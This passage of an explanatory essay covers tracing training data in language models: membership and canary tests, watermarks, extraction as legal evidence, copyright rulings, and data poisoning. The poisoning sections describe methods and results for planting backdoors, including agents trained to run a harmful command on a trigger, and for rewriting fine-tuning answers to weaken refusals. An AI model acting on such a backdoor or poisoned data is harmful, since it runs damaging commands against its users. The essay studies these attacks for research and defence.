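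Forensic science has dealt with similar difficulties. DNA analysts calculate the chance of a random match within the relevant ethnic group, because some genetic variants are much more common in one group than in another. Early studies of firearms examination always included the gun that had fired the bullet. When a later study allowed for the gun to be missing, the false positive rate rose from 0.02% to 1.5%.

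How much the neighbor problem matters depends on the claim. A newspaper loses little by naming the wrong version if the neighbor is a lightly edited copy of its own article, but its accusation is wrong if the neighbor is a rival's report on the same event.

### Replies to the argument

One reply is that this standard of proof is too high. A civil claim usually has to be only more likely true than not, and a positive membership test could count alongside other evidence, such as server records of the developer's crawler visiting the site. Rezaei and Liu hold a similar view, that an attack can guide an investigation but shouldn't serve alone as the equivalent of a DNA match. But without a false positive rate, nobody knows how much weight to give the test.

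The example of the coin-flip loss may also be unrealistic. When Hayes and colleagues repeated a training run 127 times, their attack rarely flagged non-members in any run, so few of them behaved like the letter in the example. This is some evidence that scoring other texts gives roughly the right answer when they really are comparable. But their attack used reference models trained on the same kind of data, which someone accusing a commercial developer wouldn't have.

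Zhang and colleagues object to membership inference by an outsider who has only one finished model and an ordinary text that is already public. They don't object to it in research, where the testers control the training data and can train models without a given record. An owner who plans ahead can do better than the outsider by choosing part of the text at random before publishing it.

### The canary test

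Suppose a news site generates 1,000 random strings of the same length and type, picks one at random, and hides it in the code of an article's web page. After a developer releases a model, the site computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. If the model wasn't trained on the published string, the chance that this string has the lowest loss is 1 in 1,000.

The calculation needs no other models. Whatever the peculiarities of a model that never trained on the string, only one of the 1,000 can be in first place, and the draw had a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing on it. In general, if the test counts any rank from 1 to *k* among *N* strings as a success:

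$$\text{false positive rate}\le\frac{k}{N}$$

The guarantee holds only if every string had the same chance of being drawn and the choice did not affect anything else in the training data. A meaningless string in a page's code should meet the second condition, since hardly anyone will quote it. The site also has to fix the list and the draw in advance in a way that others can check, because an owner who could pick the string afterward could fake the result. It also has to count every attempt, because someone who tests 20 unrelated models at a false positive rate of 1 in 1,000 has about a 2% chance of wrongly accusing at least one.

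Using several canaries can make up for weak memorization of each one. If a model trained on none of ten independently drawn strings on ten pages, the chance that five or more rank in the top tenth of their lists is about 1 in 600.

A high rank shows that the model trained on the string, but the string may have come from a copy of the page on another site. A low rank shows very little, because the model may have trained on the string without memorizing it. The number that Tramèr and colleagues planted had an unaided median rank of 9,018 out of a million, which would just pass a test with a 1% false positive rate. Half of such canaries would rank lower. The test also requires access to the model's token probabilities.

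Meeus and colleagues proposed hiding sequences called "copyright traps" in creative works. According to Zhang and colleagues, that proposal didn't rank the trap against other sequences that could have been used, so it gave no limit on false positives. Drawing the trap from a list would provide such a limit.

Cleaning the data is a bigger threat to traps. An owner would want to repeat the string across pages to help the model memorize it, but a developer who removes repeated passages would leave only one copy. Paraphrasing the pages or keeping only the text visible to readers would probably remove the trap altogether.

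### Watermarks and radioactive data

A text watermark spreads the mark over ordinary words. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and a program that writes or rewrites the text favors green tokens slightly enough that readers shouldn't notice. A model that trains on enough of this text picks up a slight preference for the same tokens, so the owner can check for it by counting the green tokens in text the model writes. Researchers call data that leaves such a trace "radioactive", a term from earlier work on images.

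The key is random, so if half of the tokens are green, 10,000 tokens of output should contain about 5,000 green ones by chance. A model that chooses green tokens just 52% of the time would produce about 5,200, which is four standard deviations above the expected count. A count that high would occur by chance about 3 times in 100,000. Repeated phrases must be counted only once, or a phrase the model uses often could produce a high score by accident.

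According to Zhang and colleagues, the watermark can be detected with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text carries it. That is a small share of a fine-tuning dataset, but 5% of the Olmo 3 pretraining mix would be almost 300 billion tokens, far more than any newspaper has published. The method therefore suits a company that wants to know whether a competitor fine-tuned a model on answers from the company's chatbot. It is a poor fit for novelists, because a program would have to choose some of their words.

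Removing duplicates should have little effect on a watermark, because each document can carry it in different wording. Thorough paraphrasing is more likely to remove the watermark, since it replaces the word choices that make it up.

### Winter Soldier

A developer can block canaries and traps by preventing its model from repeating any string in its training data. In *Winter Soldier* (ICLR 2026), Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues found a way around this defense by teaching models to answer a secret prompt with a secret response that did not appear in the planted text.

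The owner draws the tokens of a secret prompt and response at random from the vocabulary. A program then searches for other texts whose combined gradient points in nearly the same direction as the gradient of the secret, so that training on them changes the weights in roughly the same way as training on the secret would. The complete response doesn't appear in the planted text, but the sample that Bouaziz and colleagues print repeats fragments of the secret sequence two or three tokens long, which gives the model some direct exposure to it.

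To check a model, the owner enters the secret prompt and looks at the model's 20 most likely tokens at each position of the response. With a vocabulary of 49,136 tokens, a random token has a 20/49,136 chance, or about 0.04%, of being among those 20, which counts as a hit. For a response of five tokens, two or more hits would occur by chance less than twice in a million tests, and five hits about once in 10<sup>17</sup>. As with the canary, these probabilities follow from the random draw and don't depend on the model.

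The team pretrained models with 135 million to 1.4 billion weights on 5 to 10 billion tokens. They compared their method with others on the largest model, using either 1,000 ordinary training texts or four random secrets with five-token responses.

| Method | What the test looked for | Chance of such a result without training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss compared with a bell curve | Ordinary training texts | 87% |
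| Min-K% | Ordinary training texts | 2.5% |
| Min-K% | Random secrets | 7 in a million |
| Loss compared with a bell curve | Random secrets | 4 × 10<sup>−15</sup> |
| Winter Soldier | Random secrets | 1 × 10<sup>−55</sup> |

At 10<sup>−55</sup>, a coincidence is too unlikely to matter, so a judge would worry instead about a mistake or a dishonest draw. Only the figure in the last row follows exactly from a random draw. The other rows need further assumptions. The bell-curve test, for example, assumes a particular spread of losses.

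Less than 0.005% of the training tokens were planted text, and 0.001% was still enough in one experiment. The number of planted tokens seems to matter more than their share of the data. When the training data grew from 5 to 20 billion tokens and the planted text stayed at about 150,000 tokens, roughly the length of a long novel, the proportion of response tokens that ranked among the model's top 20 predictions fell only from 25% to 20%. Nobody has shown that the same amount would work among trillions of tokens.

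The mark survived further training on a billion tokens of clean text. When the developer's tokenizer differed from the owner's, the model still ranked 59% of the response tokens among its top 20, but the exact false positive rate no longer applied. Larger models were easier to mark.

Filtering is the method's main weakness. The planted texts are gibberish, and a standard quality classifier marked every one as low quality, so a developer that filters its data as carefully as the Olmo team would probably discard them. Bouaziz and colleagues didn't test deduplication or paraphrasing, but both would probably weaken the method. In the experiment with 150,000 tokens, each planted text must have appeared about nine times. Deduplicating to one copy of each would reduce their share of the training data to roughly 0.0003%, below the 0.001% that still worked, although an owner could plant more distinct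 texts. Paraphrasing would change the exact tokens that produce the gradient.

### When a long passage counts as proof

None of these marks helps an owner whose text is already online without one. Extraction does, if the passage is long and unusual enough. Zhang and colleagues explain why with a rough limit that resembles the one for canaries:

$$\text{false positive rate}\lesssim\frac{\text{number of prompts tried}}{\text{number of plausible outputs}}$$

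Suppose each token of a 50-token passage had two equally plausible choices. There would be about 10<sup>15</sup> possible passages, so someone who tried a million prompts would have about a one in a billion chance of getting the right one by luck. A ten-token passage would have only 1,024 possibilities, so a match would prove nothing. Real continuations aren't equally likely, and nobody can count the plausible ones exactly. But if the passage is long and distinctive and few prompts were tried, a match is unlikely to be luck even if the estimate is far off.

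The limit also explains some misleading results. The continuation of "1 2 3 4" has hardly any alternatives, and there are none when the prompt already contains the passage. A program that searches for a prompt to produce a chosen sentence in effect tries a vast number of prompts, which explains how Llama 2 produced Jalen Brunson's remark.

Extracting a passage from a model shows that the words were in the training corpus but doesn't identify which copy supplied them, as the quotations in Ta-Nehisi Coates's book illustrate. *Winter Soldier* describes a model producing a sequence that was in no training document. But its longest responses were ten tokens and required engineered text, so it gives little reason to doubt that a 50-token passage extracted from a newspaper was in the training data.

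Summaries are much weaker evidence. Some authors who sued OpenAI pointed out that ChatGPT could summarize their books, but a model could learn to do that from a Wikipedia page and a few reviews.

A chatbot may also have looked the text up. Many products search the web while answering and add the page they find to the model's input, and the model can then copy from it. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining regurgitation*, cites CNN's lawsuit against Perplexity, which describes a browser assistant reproducing a paywalled article. Such copying may be infringement, but it isn't evidence of what the model trained on. An investigator should test the model with web search switched off.

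### How often OpenAI's models repeat articles

In many American lawsuits, plaintiffs don't need a membership test to prove that their works were copied for training. Lemley and Cooper (2026), in *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, note that defendants concede that their training data contains copies and defend them as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Memorization still matters in these cases because it bears on what the model does with the works and on whether the model itself is a copy.

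In the *New York Times* case, the figures differed widely depending on whether experts searched existing conversations or deliberately tried to draw text out. In September 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and five news organizations each asked the court to decide the case, or parts of it, without a trial. OpenAI's expert had searched 20 million ChatGPT conversations and found 24 instances of word-for-word copying, a rate of 0.00012%. As Rijo reports, the publishers' experts found a rate of 0.00011% for the *Times* and lower rates for others, and the longest passages were 29 and 43 words. The publishers' experts also used more than 250 million prompts to try to draw text out, some of them on models the public can't use. They got parts of fewer than 2.6% of the works and on average less than 4.4% of each.

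The first set of figures describes ordinary use, and the second describes what the models can be made to reveal. Ordinary users rarely ask for the next paragraph of an old article, and a filter may stop the model if they do, so a low rate in chat logs is weak evidence of what the weights contain. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works, so even the 2.6% in the second set would be about 280,000 works. Neither rate settles whether the model trained on a particular article. One sufficiently long passage could settle it, and 43 words is only slightly above the usual minimum of about 38.

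The parties also dispute which figure matters legally. According to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026), OpenAI relies on the 24 instances to argue that its training was transformative, meaning that it used the articles for a new purpose. OpenAI also accuses the publishers of confusing training with ChatGPT's separate web search. The law professor Matthew Sag similarly argues, in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026), that courts should judge a model by its outputs under realistic conditions. The court hadn't ruled as of November 2, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

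### Whether a model contains copies

In November 2025, two courts disagreed about whether a model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In Munich, a regional court sided with GEMA, a German society that collects royalties for musicians, and held that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics that had appeared in its outputs. In London, the High Court rejected a claim by the picture agency Getty Images against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Justice Joanna Smith found that "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2025).

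GEMA could point to lyrics that ChatGPT had produced, but Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stored its pictures, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains. Getty argued that the model was an "infringing copy" because making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. The judge's statement about storage is therefore a weak precedent for a case in which someone has extracted a whole book.

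The Munich court went further in July 2026, in a case GEMA brought against the music generator Suno over six songs. According to The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), the court held that memorization in the model is itself reproduction, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores a work imperfectly. Suno has to pay damages, Rath reports in *Klage der Gema* (2026).

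American courts haven't yet decided when a model contains a copy of a work it trained on. Lemley and Cooper expect them to hold that it does only if the work is easy to extract. By that standard, Llama 3.1 70B would probably contain the first Harry Potter novel but not *Sandman Slim*, although it trained on both. They think this is the most likely reading of current law but an unsatisfying policy. Lemley has represented Stability AI, Meta and Anthropic in copyright cases, though he had no clients as of July 2026.

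Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. A key issue is whether something can be an infringing copy without storing the work. If the court decides it can, a claimant in Britain might win without extracting any pictures, but would still have to show that the developer trained on its work.

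## Using knowledge of the sources to poison a model

An attacker who knows which sources a model learned from can choose the ones where a change would matter. Suppose the maker of the drug in the clinic's letter wants chatbots to stop mentioning hives. Adding one false page to the billions that developers collect would almost certainly make no difference. But if the company finds out that chatbots take most of what they write about the drug from an encyclopedia article, a patients' forum and a few health sites, it knows which pages to change. It could learn this from a published corpus, the sources a chatbot lists under its answers or, less reliably, attribution scores.

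Some attackers want to spread a claim, as this company does. Others want to create a backdoor, a behavior that the model shows only when its input contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. Ordinary tests rarely reveal a backdoor because the model behaves normally without the trigger. Poisoning can also make other people's records easier to extract, as in the experiments with planted six-digit numbers.

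### Training data and search results

Editing a web page does not change the weights of an existing model. The edit can reach the developer's next model only if a crawler copies the page and the developer's filters keep it, which may take a year or never happen. If a chatbot searches the web, a false page can affect its answers as soon as the search engine lists it. The effect ends when the page disappears from the results.

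*Poisoning AI Training Data* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a reporter who tried this on search. The reporter spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, citing a championship that doesn't exist. Within 24 hours, Google's AI answers and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking, though Claude did not. Despite the post's title, this did not poison any training data, since no developer crawls the web, trains a model and releases it within a day. The test was also easy, because hardly any other page could have answered the question. The drug company would have to compete with package leaflets and real patients' reports.

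A developer can't delete a false page from a finished model the way a search provider can block one as soon as somebody notices it. Later training on clean data sometimes weakens the effect of the poisoning. *Pravda in the pipeline*, an April 2026 audit by the Atlantic Council's DFRLab research group, is therefore too pessimistic when it argues that the only remedy for poisoned weights is to retrain the whole model.

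### Lapsed addresses and timed edits

Researchers studying poisoning long assumed that an attacker could get material into the training data. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) first showed that this was realistic for large web datasets. It describes two ways to do it, both of which depend on knowing exactly which pages a dataset uses.

Some datasets are lists of web addresses. LAION-400M, for example, lists the addresses and captions of about 400 million pictures, and each user downloads the pictures separately. If the owner of a listed site stops paying for its domain name, anyone can buy the name and put different pictures at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues calculated that $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of LAION-400M. They bought a few lapsed domains for each of ten datasets, served error messages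 instead of pictures, and counted more than 800 downloads that an attacker could have poisoned.

Researchers tested poisoning on their own copy of LAION-400M. Replacing 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, made a newly trained model misclassify a chosen picture as intended 60% of the time.

Wikipedia is harder to poison, because editors usually undo vandalism within minutes. But developers train on snapshots of the site, and the program that makes a snapshot goes through the articles in a predictable order, so an attacker can estimate when it will reach an article and edit that article shortly before. About 32% of reversions took longer than an hour. Carlini and colleagues estimated from edit histories that an attacker could get false text into 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot. The median for other languages was higher, at 8.2%, partly because snapshots of smaller editions are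 easier to predict. The estimates ignore account blocks and limits on editing speed, so a real attacker would fall far short of them, but a few hundred articles would be far less than 6.5%.

The team did not poison any public datasets or edit any articles. They looked for signs that somebody had already used lapsed domains this way, and the only domain that fit the pattern belonged to a speculator who was showing advertisements.

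Both weaknesses have partial fixes. A dataset can list a hash of each picture, which is a short code that changes whenever the picture does. Six of the datasets now do this. But checking hashes also throws out pictures that were merely resized or compressed. In one older dataset, 2.9 million pictures were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hash. For Wikipedia, the team suggested processing articles in random order or holding each snapshot back while editors catch up. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors undo in time from 50% to 90%.

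### Two hundred and fifty documents

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that the success of a simple backdoor depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their percentage of the training data. Measuring the poison as a percentage therefore makes such attacks on larger models look harder than they are. For example, 0.01% of the Olmo 3 training mix would be almost 600 million tokens, more than most attackers could place.

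"Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples" reports on 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights, pretrained on data that included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. The documents were meant to teach the models to write gibberish after a trigger. The backdoor didn't work with 100 documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, although the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the largest model's data. Larger models probably learn more from each example, which would make up for the dilution. Fine-tuning gave a similar result: raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the attack's success.

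Anthropic, which took part in the study, describes the planted behaviors as "low-stakes", and producing gibberish is among the easiest behaviors to teach. Souly and colleagues didn't test whether the gibberish backdoor survives the training that turns a base model into a chatbot. When they continued pretraining on clean text, another backdoor, which switched the model from English to German, slowly weakened. The experiments were also well below commercial scale. In the Olmo 3 mix, 420,000 tokens would be about 0.000007%, less than a twentieth of the lowest share they tested.

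An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything does need a share of the data. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share *ε* of the pretraining tokens and measured the damage on clean text. They used perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the loss, and found roughly this relation:

$$\frac{\text{perplexity of the poisoned model}}{\text{perplexity of the clean model}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

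The constants *C* and *a* depend on the size of the model and the length of training. If the corpus doubles while these constants and the amount of poison stay the same, *ε* halves and the damage shrinks by a factor of 2<sup>*a*</sup>. Growing corpora therefore offer some protection against general sabotage, but not against a simple backdoor.

### From a web comment to a training corpus

Souly and colleagues put their documents straight into the training data, whereas a real attacker has to get them past a crawler and a series of filters. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often comments under other people's web pages would make it. Their method, HalfLife, multiplies three probabilities:

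$$P(\text{included})=P(\text{page has comments})\times P(\text{comment extracted})\times P(\text{page passes the filters})$$

Each of the last two applies only to pages that passed the stage before.

1. The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and detected comments on 3.4% of them.
2. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced real comments with test comments. They then ran a program that the Olmo team uses to pull plain text out of web pages. It kept 71.9% of the test comments.
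3. They ran the Olmo 3 filters on what was left. Rules about length, repetition and the like kept 28.8% of the pages, language checks kept 40.4% of those, and a quality filter kept 47.1% of the remainder. Together that is 5.5%. With the original comments in place the figure was 7.2%, so the filters removed most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

The product is about 0.13%. At that rate, an attacker who wants 250 poisoned pages in the corpus has to try roughly 190,000 pages.

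That number is for an attacker who picks pages at random, and about 97% of pages show no comments. An attacker who skipped those would get about 4% of successfully posted comments into the corpus. But the 3.4% understates how hard it is to post, because many pages that show comments don't accept them from strangers. In a larger count, Graf and colleagues found that only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments let people post without an account. The team posted nothing on real sites, so the estimate also leaves out the effect of moderators and spam filters.

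The target of 250 is also questionable. It comes from a study whose documents averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas the test comments averaged 37.5 words, or about 50 tokens, so 250 comments would contain about 3% as much text as 250 of those documents. Gibberish would also be a poor choice against a developer who uses a language model to rephrase web pages, as some do to improve them. When Graf and colleagues tested such rephrasing, plain claims that one company is better than another survived in 65.3% of documents, while garbled text survived in 1.2%.

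The team tried to exploit knowledge of the filters by having a language model revise comments over several rounds, using the filters' results as feedback, but this didn't significantly increase the comments' survival.

Advertisements failed completely as a way to get text into training data. An advertiser can buy space on thousands of sites without asking their owners, but the browser fetches the advertisement separately after loading the page, and Common Crawl saves only the original page. Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements among more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl. They then loaded 10,000 pages in a real browser. This time most advertisements appeared, but inside separate frames that text extraction doesn't reach, and none of the text outside the frames came from an advertiser.

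### What later training removes

A comment that gets into the corpus may still fail to change the model. Graf and colleagues pretrained models on text that favored one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus, and then fine-tuned them on clean conversations. They measured how often a model gave a higher probability to a sentence favoring the attacker's company than to the same sentence with the company names swapped. The table shows how many percentage points higher this rate was for each poisoned model than for a clean model of the same size.

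| Weights in the model | 0.001% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.001% poison, after | 0.1% poison, before fine-tuning | 0.1% poison, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 1.8 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 4.2 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 1.5 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 2.3 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

Fine-tuning removed most of the effect, and more of it in the larger models. The few points that remained may be noise, since each company pair had only 20 test questions. Even the lowest dose, 0.001% of the training data, was far more than 250 comments. For the largest model, it was about 520,000 tokens, or some 10,000 comments of the length used in the HalfLife test. At an inclusion rate of 0.13%, placing that many would take almost eight million attempts.

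Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found a backdoor that lasted much better. They pretrained models with up to 4 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, then used only clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a harmful command. Each test gave the agent 32 tries and counted as a success if it ran the command at least once. When 0.1% of the pretraining data was poisoned and the trigger was ordinary text, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. With a rare string as the trigger, the largest model's success rate was 10.5%.

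These results and the fading in the table suggest opposite effects of model size. This may be because clean conversations constantly train the model on how to compare and recommend things, but rarely affect a response tied to one trigger. If so, the effect of the drug company's plan to suppress a side effect is more likely to fade than a saboteur's backdoor.

The high success rate took about half a million poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the corpus, going by the document counts that Hu and colleagues give. With 2,500 documents and the rare trigger, the largest model ran the command in 1.4% of tests, a figure based on a single training run. A harmful action thus seems to need many more poisoned documents than gibberish does. Like Souly's team, Hu and colleagues placed the poison directly in the corpus, so an attacker would also face the HalfLife losses.

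According to *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026), later training that rewards a model for good results on harmless tasks can strengthen a backdoor that was almost inactive. The backdoor in that experiment came from fine-tuning data in which less than 1% of the examples were poisoned.

### Influence functions in reverse

All of these attacks add text that openly shows or states what the attacker wants. A subtler approach is to use attribution to find the documents that already matter most for a behavior, then edit those. Rosser, Kirk and colleagues (2026) did this in *Infusion* by running the influence function backward. The function normally estimates how a document affected the model, but they used it to work out what change to a document would move the model in a chosen direction.

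Let *f* measure the behavior the attacker wants, for instance the log-probability of a wrong label. If the attacker changes document *z* by a small edit *δ*, then:

$$\text{change in }f\approx-\frac{1}{n}\,\nabla f^{\top}H^{-1}\big[\nabla_z\nabla_\theta\,\text{loss}(z)\big]\,\delta$$

The only new part is the bracket, which describes how the document's pull on the weights changes when its content changes. In the earlier example, where a model's single weight is the mean of 1, 2, 3 and 10, changing the 10 to 12 gives an estimated shift of 2/4 = 0.5, which is exact. For a picture, everything in front of *δ* gives a list of numbers, one for each pixel value, and the attacker nudges each value in the direction given by its number.

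Rosser and colleagues trained a small classifier on 45,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. For each of 200 test pictures, they took each of the ten classes in turn as the attacker's target, edited the 100 most influential training pictures, and repeated the last of ten passes over the training data. The model then chose the target class in 37% of the 2,000 cases, up from 10% before the edits. The starting figure was 10% because the ten targets for each picture include the class the model already chose. Of the other 1,800 cases, the edits flipped 547, or 30%.

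Those conditions favored the attacker, who had the model's weights and could edit exactly the 100 pictures that mattered. Edits computed on one type of network worked only weakly on another, and the effect shrank when the team repeated more of the training. Replacing the 100 pictures with mislabeled copies of the test picture worked better, although anyone checking the data would spot the copies more easily.

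The method achieved very little on language. The team tried to make a model with 8 million weights, trained on simple children's stories, write one animal's name in place of another's. Editing 100 stories changed the model's top prediction in about 0.1% of the relevant places. The edits replaced about a tenth of the tokens, and the one story printed in the paper was so garbled that a quality filter might well remove it. In experiments with ciphers, the method mostly strengthened tendencies that the model already had.

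Other researchers had found that deleting influential examples, or giving them extra weight, often has no more effect than doing the same to random examples. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that this happens because changing an example's weight is a poor way to use it, not because influence scores pick the wrong examples. They fine-tuned four open-weight models and chose 2.5% of the examples by their influence on whether a model admits that a question has no known answer. Deleting those examples or doubling their weight had weak, erratic effects, sometimes the opposite of what the scores predicted. Keeping the questions but rewriting the answers shifted the behavior strongly in either direction.

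They repeated the comparison on one model's refusals of harmful requests. Higher scores in the table mean a safer model, and the rewritten answers were meant to make it less safe.

| Safety test | Unchanged data | Influential examples deleted | Influential answers rewritten | Random answers rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.416 | 0.631 |
| WildGuard | 0.937 | 0.947 | 0.514 | 0.677 |
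| TrustLLM | 0.763 | 0.738 | 0.445 | 0.573 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.792 | 0.784 | 0.334 | 0.346 |
| DAN | 0.693 | 0.667 | 0.567 | 0.520 |

So influential examples are hard to exploit by reweighting but not by rewriting. The table also suggests that an attacker who can rewrite answers doesn't depend much on attribution. Choosing influential examples clearly did more damage than choosing at random on the first three tests, almost the same on WildJailbreak, and less on DAN. Getting access to the fine-tuning data would be harder, because developers usually select it in private and a stranger who posts on the web can't reach it.

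### Propaganda in Common Crawl

Pravda is a network of pro-Kremlin websites that has published millions of articles, far more than people are likely to read. DFRLab considers it almost certain that the network aims to influence language models. DFRLab found about 40,000 pages from the English-language Pravda site in Common Crawl by November 2025, compared with 37 a year earlier. The network runs its own sites, so it doesn't need permission to publish, unlike someone leaving comments on other people's sites. It also gives crawlers a full list of its pages.

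The evidence on Pravda doesn't support DFRLab's conclusion that propaganda has already compromised training data. A single monthly release of Common Crawl contains roughly 2 billion items, and each developer filters them differently. The audit's test model, the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, has a knowledge cutoff of December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so testing it couldn't show whether any model had learned from them. The audit also cites the 250-document result as a reason for alarm, but that result concerned gibberish after a trigger, not opinions about a war.

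The same model gave mixed results on older propaganda. DFRLab gave it the opening of a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, and it completed the article almost word for word. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times in 2023. Common Crawl also held nearly 10,000 pages of a site from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, but the model reproduced none of the text DFRLab tried. It may still have trained on those pages without memorizing them. Glassbridge, a network of sites that spread Chinese state media, accidentally kept most of its articles out of Common Crawl. Its pages load their articles with a script, as advertisements do, so Common Crawl saved the pages without the article text.

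The RT article was clearly in the training data in some form, but the model's ability to recite it when given its opening doesn't show that the model will present its claim as fact. The audit didn't report whether the model repeats the claim when someone asks about the laboratories in ordinary words. Even if the model does, the article might not be the cause, because many other sites repeated the same story. Measuring the effect of the Pravda pages would require retraining a model without them, as would testing any other claim about what caused an output.

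## Cheating the tracing methods

Unlike poisoning, which changes what a model does, some attacks leave the model almost unchanged and alter the result of an attribution or membership test. These attacks become worthwhile once money, credit or blame depends on that result. A company that sells training data gains from higher attribution scores. A developer that trained on the clinic's letter gains from a negative membership test, and someone whose data no developer used could gain from faked evidence that one did.

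There has been little to gain in court so far from cheating the tracing methods. Ertan, Böge and colleagues (*On the Evidentiary Limits of Membership Inference for Copyright Auditing*, 2026) point out that the 2025 ruling in *Bartz v. Anthropic* relied on company documents and admissions, with no technical analysis of the model.

### Suppliers who inflate their payments

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Attacks on Data Attribution*, assumed a developer that buys new data regularly and pays by attribution score. For each test query, the 100 training examples with the highest scores earn a fixed sum and the rest earn nothing. A supplier's share of the money is then:

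$$\text{share}=\frac{\text{supplier's examples in the top 100, added up over all queries}}{100\times\text{number of queries}}$$

The total is fixed, so whatever a cheating supplier gains, the other suppliers lose.

The cheating supplier starts with real examples and alters them slightly, so they still look normal. In the Shadow Attack, the supplier trains substitute models on its own examples and data similar to the developer's, then adjusts its examples to score higher on the substitutes. This requires knowing what kind of data the developer uses and roughly how it trains. The Outlier Attack requires only querying the developer's current model. The supplier alters each example until the model becomes less sure of the right answer, but leaves the label correct, because a wrong label is easy to spot and tends to count as harmful. Neither attack requires the developer's weights, the other suppliers'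 data or the attribution scores.

Outliers score high because the influence function multiplies by the training example's gradient, which is usually large for examples the model predicts badly. Such an example can push the model strongly toward some answers and away from others, and the scheme pays for the high scores without deducting anything for the low ones. The supplier has to tune its examples on the previous round's model, but Wang and colleagues show that the scores carry over to the next model if most of the training data stays the same.

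The table gives the payment after each attack as a percentage of the payment for the unaltered examples, so 200% means the payment doubled. Data Shapley, in the second row, scores an example by how much it improves the model, averaged over many subsets of the data.

| Model and data | Attribution method | Shadow Attack | Outlier Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple classifier, handwritten digits | Influence function | 456% | 644% |
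| Small network, handwritten digits | Data Shapley | 286% | 195% |
| Larger network, handwritten digits | TRAK | 417% | 596% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 photographs | TRAK | 217% | 185% |
| Small language model, Shakespeare | TRAK | Not tested | 263% |

In the first row, the supplier provided 100 of 11,000 pictures and held about one of the 100 paid places for a typical query. The Outlier Attack gave it about six. For photographs, random noise alone raised the supplier's share from 0.95% to 1.25%, more than a third of what the Outlier Attack gained, so those results are less impressive than they look. The only language model was tiny, so the figures are weak evidence about payments for web-scale text. Yadav, Wu and Chaudhuri (2024) also tampered with influence scores systematically in *Influence-based Attributions can be Manipulated*, but on simple classifiers.

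A method such as TrackStar, which scales every gradient to the same length, should be harder to fool with outliers, though Wang and colleagues didn't test it. Another possible safeguard is to have the supplier register a dated hash of each record on creating it, before the supplier can query the model. The supplier then couldn't tune an old record to a newer model without being caught.

### Credit for patients who don't exist

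In federated learning, the server never sees the participants' records, so it has to assign credit based on the changes to the shared model that each participant sends. Gao, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed*, tested this with ten participants, who each held about 3,000 pictures from only some of the classes. The server used a version of the Shapley value, which averages how much a participant's changes improve the model when added to the changes from different groups of other participants.

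The cheating participant, normally ranked last, generated a small batch of artificial pictures, mostly of classes missing from its own data, and trained on them along with its real ones. It tuned the batch so that its changes to the model would look ordinary in size and direction. On CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network, its share of the credit rose from 5.5% to 16.8%, and it moved from tenth place to second. Across nine combinations of network and dataset, it finished between second and seventh. The ranks are more informative than the shares, which depend on how the team rescaled the raw scores.

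The attack changed accuracy by between −4.4 and +7.1 percentage points, so Gao and colleagues are only roughly right to describe it as harmless to accuracy. Where accuracy rose, the participant could argue that it had earned the credit, because its artificial pictures filled a real gap. But hospitals that pay a partner for scans of a rare disease want scans of real patients, and this partner would be paid for artificial ones.

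The team tried one standard defense, which discards changes that lie far from everyone else's. It caught the attacker in at most 2% of rounds, while picking a participant at random would have caught the attacker in 10%. According to Gao and colleagues, nobody has designed a defense specifically for this problem. Hashing each scan when the scanner takes it would help if an auditor could check that the hospital trained on nothing else. The experiments tested only one attacker at a time.

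### A training record without the letter

Suppose the patient's lawyer presents a membership test that flags the letter as training data, and the developer responds with a training record that doesn't include the letter. Such a record lists the saved weights and the batch of examples for each training step, so an expert can rerun a step and check that the batch produces the next set of weights.

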